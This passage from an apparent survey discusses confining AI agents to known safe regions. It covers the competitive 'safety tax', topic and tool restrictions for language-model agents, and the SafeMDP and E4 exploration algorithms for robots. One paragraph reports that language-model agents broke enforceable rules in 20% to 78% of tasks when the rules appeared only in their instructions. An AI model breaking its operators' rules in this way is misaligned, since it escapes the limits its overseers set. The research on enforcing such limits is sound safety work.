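Other work describes the same pressure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one, and countries may face a similar choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence, argues that the United States and China are already minimising the tax. Its evidence includes the closure of safety teams at major laboratories, though the closures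 could have had other causes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and reduces capability only slightly.

Another drawback of confinement is that a customer would be giving up performance now for a proof that might not apply to the real world. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that the guarantees of guaranteed safe AI depend on the chosen specification and world model.

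The strength of the argument depends on how much confinement limits the agent and on who suffers the harm. In the maze, the confined agent lost almost half of the goals with one encoder and none with another. A user who pays for every collision would not prefer the unfiltered planner either. The argument is more convincing when the damage falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

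Many high-stakes industries already accept operating limits. Airliners have limits on speed and altitude, and no airline buys a rival model to avoid them. Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system may drive. A confined agent fits easily into such a market, but this argument hardly applies to general-purpose assistants, which people buy because they have no fixed limits.

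Regulation can also bind every competitor at once. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), drug companies compete hard to be first but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators demand extensive testing before a sale, companies are liable for harm, and patients and doctors prefer proven drugs. AI lacks most of these pressures. The paper compares AI with algorithmic trading, where firms competed on speed before exchanges had adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to sudden crashes. Dung and Mai add that publicly funded projects face less competition and could accept a higher tax. However, a national rule does not bind foreign competitors, and inspectors would need a way to check that an agent is really confined.

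The remaining reply is that the region can grow, which would shrink the loss over time. This requires that somebody can define and measure the region.

### What a language-model agent could stay inside

A language-model agent accepts any text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The agent therefore almost never meets the same situation twice, so counting visits to each state, as E3 does, won't work unless similar situations are grouped into one state. Research from 2025 and 2026 instead restricts the agent's topics, its tools or the conditions in which it may act.

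An agent restricted by topic can wrongly refuse requests that belong to its role or wrongly accept requests that don't. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gives each agent a role and a list of forbidden behaviours in its instructions, then measures how often it accepts requests within the role and refuses those outside it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes a detector for out-of-scope requests that needs no labelled examples of them.

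Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, go further and prove a bound. A general model L proposes a response y to a prompt x. A small guide model G, trained only on text about the permitted topic, computes the probability of y without seeing the prompt. The system accepts y if

log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN,

where N is the length of y in tokens and k is a chosen constant. After T rejected proposals, it gives no answer. An accepted response can be at most 2^(kN) times as probable under L as under G, and there are at most T attempts. For every prompt, the probability of the response y is therefore at most

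T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

No cleverly worded attack can raise this bound, because G never sees the prompt.

The guarantee lowers the model's performance. On a benchmark of biomedical questions, the unrestricted model scored 73.4%. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of each off-topic response in a test collection, the score fell to 66.7%, and with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ it fell to 47.7%. The limit applies to each response separately, so a billion off-topic responses with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ each could together appear 10% of the time. Because G does not use the prompt, it can accept an answer that fits the topic but not the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot answers "Once a year" when asked how often to shower.

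An agent can complete just as many tasks when its tools are restricted. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, distinguish general-purpose agents, which may control a whole computer, from domain-specific ones, such as an airline's booking agent with a handful of tools. They studied three benchmarks with rules precise enough to verify. Ordinary program checks could enforce 74% of the rules, for example by refusing to cancel a flight that has already departed. When the rules appeared only in the instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One possible reason is that agents try something else after a refusal. For narrow agents, this is direct evidence against the competitiveness argument, though the checks could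 not enforce the remaining quarter of the rules.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, adapt the operational design domain to language-model agents. They define it as a certified subset of world states, described by the physical surroundings, the sensors, the context, the agent's authorisations and social rules. The guarantees apply only within this subset. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. It skips one because of a medical procedure, and drives slowly along a dim corridor instead of refusing to enter it. This is a proposal, and the difficult part remains open. Bensalem and colleagues point out that shields for reinforcement learning require knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, which is not available for the environments of language-model agents.

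All of these regions are defined by what somebody has permitted, while a known state in E3 is one the agent has visited often enough to predict what its actions will do there. An agent can stay on its topic, use only approved tools and still work on a database where nobody knows what the next command will do. For a narrow agent, engineers might list the relevant database states and test each command in them. For a general-purpose agent with a web browser, each page can present a new situation, and none of this work provides an explored region in E3's sense.

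### SafeMDP: expanding only to certified states

For a robot, the region can grow from the inside. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state s has a safety value r(s), which must be at least h. The agent can measure this value, with some noise, only by visiting the state. It starts from a small set of states that it knows to be safe, and their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state s only if it meets three conditions:

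- **Safe:** some state s′ already in the set satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here l(s′) is a lower confidence bound on the safety value at s′, d is the distance between the states, and L limits how fast safety can change with distance.
- **Reachable:** one action leads from the set to s.
- **Returnable:** a route leads from s back to the set through states that also pass the safety test.

For example, with h = 0, L = 0.1 per metre and l(s′) = 0.35, every state within 3.5 metres of s′ passes the safety test.

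SafeMDP visits the state with the most uncertain safety value among those whose measurement could extend the set. It measures the value there, updates a Gaussian process that predicts the safety values of other states and their uncertainty, and repeats the test. If the safety value varies smoothly enough and the measurement noise is bounded, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually certifies every state that any algorithm could certify with measurements of accuracy ε.

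The researchers tested SafeMDP with a simulated rover on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could be damaged on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, so they set the safety limit at 25. One corner of the map had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 steps of the algorithm and stayed out of the crater. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety condition, it drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

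The theorem does not cover this run, because the researchers used narrower confidence intervals than it requires and tuned the Gaussian process to the terrain. SafeMDP also assumes that each action has one known outcome, which removes the uncertainty about outcomes that E3 uses visit counts to resolve.

### E4: entering the unknown with a way out

SafeMDP never enters a state it has not certified. E4 does so deliberately, and relies on getting out in time. Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E⁴)*, give every action a safety cost between 0 and c_max, and limit the expected discounted total to a budget d. When the agent needs to learn more, it goes through a cycle:

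1. An exploration policy takes it from the known states to an unknown one.
2. There it follows E3's balanced wandering.
3. Before each step, it calculates the worst-case cost of escaping to the known states. It assumes that every unknown step costs c_max and that the transitions are the worst in an uncertainty set, a collection of models consistent with its data and prior knowledge. If another step might leave too little of the budget for an escape, it switches to the escape policy.
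4. Back among the known states, it follows a low-cost policy for a while before it explores again.

In the paper's worked example, c_max is 1, the discount factor is 0.98 and d is 25. One excursion has a budget of 17.5, enough for 21 steps at the maximum cost. Getting from any state to any other takes at most 3 steps on average, so the agent can wander for 18 steps before it has to turn back. It must then spend 196 low-cost steps among the known states.

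The guarantee needs strong assumptions. The agent must be able to get from every state to every other within a limited expected number of steps, which rules out environments where it could get trapped in a crater or fall fatally. Every known state must have a low-cost policy that keeps the agent among the known states. The uncertainty set must also contain the truth, even for states about which the agent has little or no data. If this fails with probability 10⁻⁵ for each unknown state-action pair, then 1,000 unknown states with four actions each add 4 percentage points to the probability that the guarantee fails.

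The budget must also cover several unknown steps at the maximum cost, four in the example. This is reasonable when the cost is energy, money or wear. If a single unknown step might kill somebody, no acceptable budget covers four such steps, so E4 can't begin to explore.

Making states known takes as much experience as in E3, because the required number of visits contains the same fourth power. With only ten states and the example's values (196 steps per run, a largest possible total cost of 50 and ε = 1), that fourth power is about 9 × 10¹⁹, before the factors for variance and confidence.

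### Why each enlargement needs a new proof

Suppose exploration shows that the courtyard is safe. The old proof still holds, but only for the old shield, which forbids the gate. A verifier has to rerun the deletion algorithm on the larger set of known states before the robot may use the courtyard.

One new state can change the result for several others. In the earlier three-state example, the shield forbade the move from B to C because C's only action might lead to an unknown state. If that state is found to be safe and to lead back to A, the shield can permit C, the new state, and the move from B to C. With an exit budget, the verifier must also recalculate the failure probability. The old calculation stopped at the exit, so the new one must extend through the courtyard and include any failures that could happen there.

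The novelty detector has to accept the courtyard too, so engineers must recalibrate its threshold. If they retrain the encoder on images of the courtyard, it may map every old street to new latent states. The visit counts, thresholds and barrier functions would then refer to latent states that the encoder no longer produces. Keeping the old encoder avoids this problem, but because it was not trained on the courtyard, it may map the courtyard to the latent states of a familiar street.

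Each new proof also adds a chance of error. If each of 100 enlargements has a 1% chance of resting on misleading data, the chances add up to 100%, and the joint guarantee is worthless. Engineers can instead allow the k-th enlargement an error probability of δ = 0.01/(k(k + 1)), which keeps the total at or below 0.01 however many enlargements follow. The hundredth enlargement is then allowed an error probability of about one in a million. It needs only about 2.6 times as much data as an equally difficult first one, because the required number of samples usually grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. SafeMDP's theorem widens the confidence intervals over time for the same reason.

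### States that nobody can certify from inside

SafeMDP's theory also shows where the region must stop growing. The agent can't reach a safe area surrounded by unsafe ground without breaking the safety rule. It also isn't allowed to enter a safe area that it couldn't return from.

Safe ground can still block the agent. Suppose the measurement accuracy ε is 0.05 and L is 0.1 per metre. To certify the ground one metre ahead, the agent needs a safety margin of at least 0.15 where it stands. A strip two metres wide with a margin of 0.1 is safe, but the agent can't certify a way across it. Better measurements would solve this, but if the margin were 0.05, even perfect measurements would not be enough.

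These limits assume that the agent knows L, and data from inside the region can't establish how fast safety changes beyond it. Two worlds could be identical in every known state and for every permitted action, yet the courtyard behind the gate could be level ground in one and contain an open shaft in the other. The robot's observations inside the region are equally likely in both worlds, so a procedure is as likely to certify the courtyard with the shaft as the level one. SafeMDP avoids this problem only by assuming that safety changes gradually, and a shaft behind a gate violates that assumption.

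To certify a walled courtyard that the agent has not explored, engineers need information from outside the explored region. It could come from a reliable map, a new sensor that can see over the wall, or a mentor who has already been through the gate.
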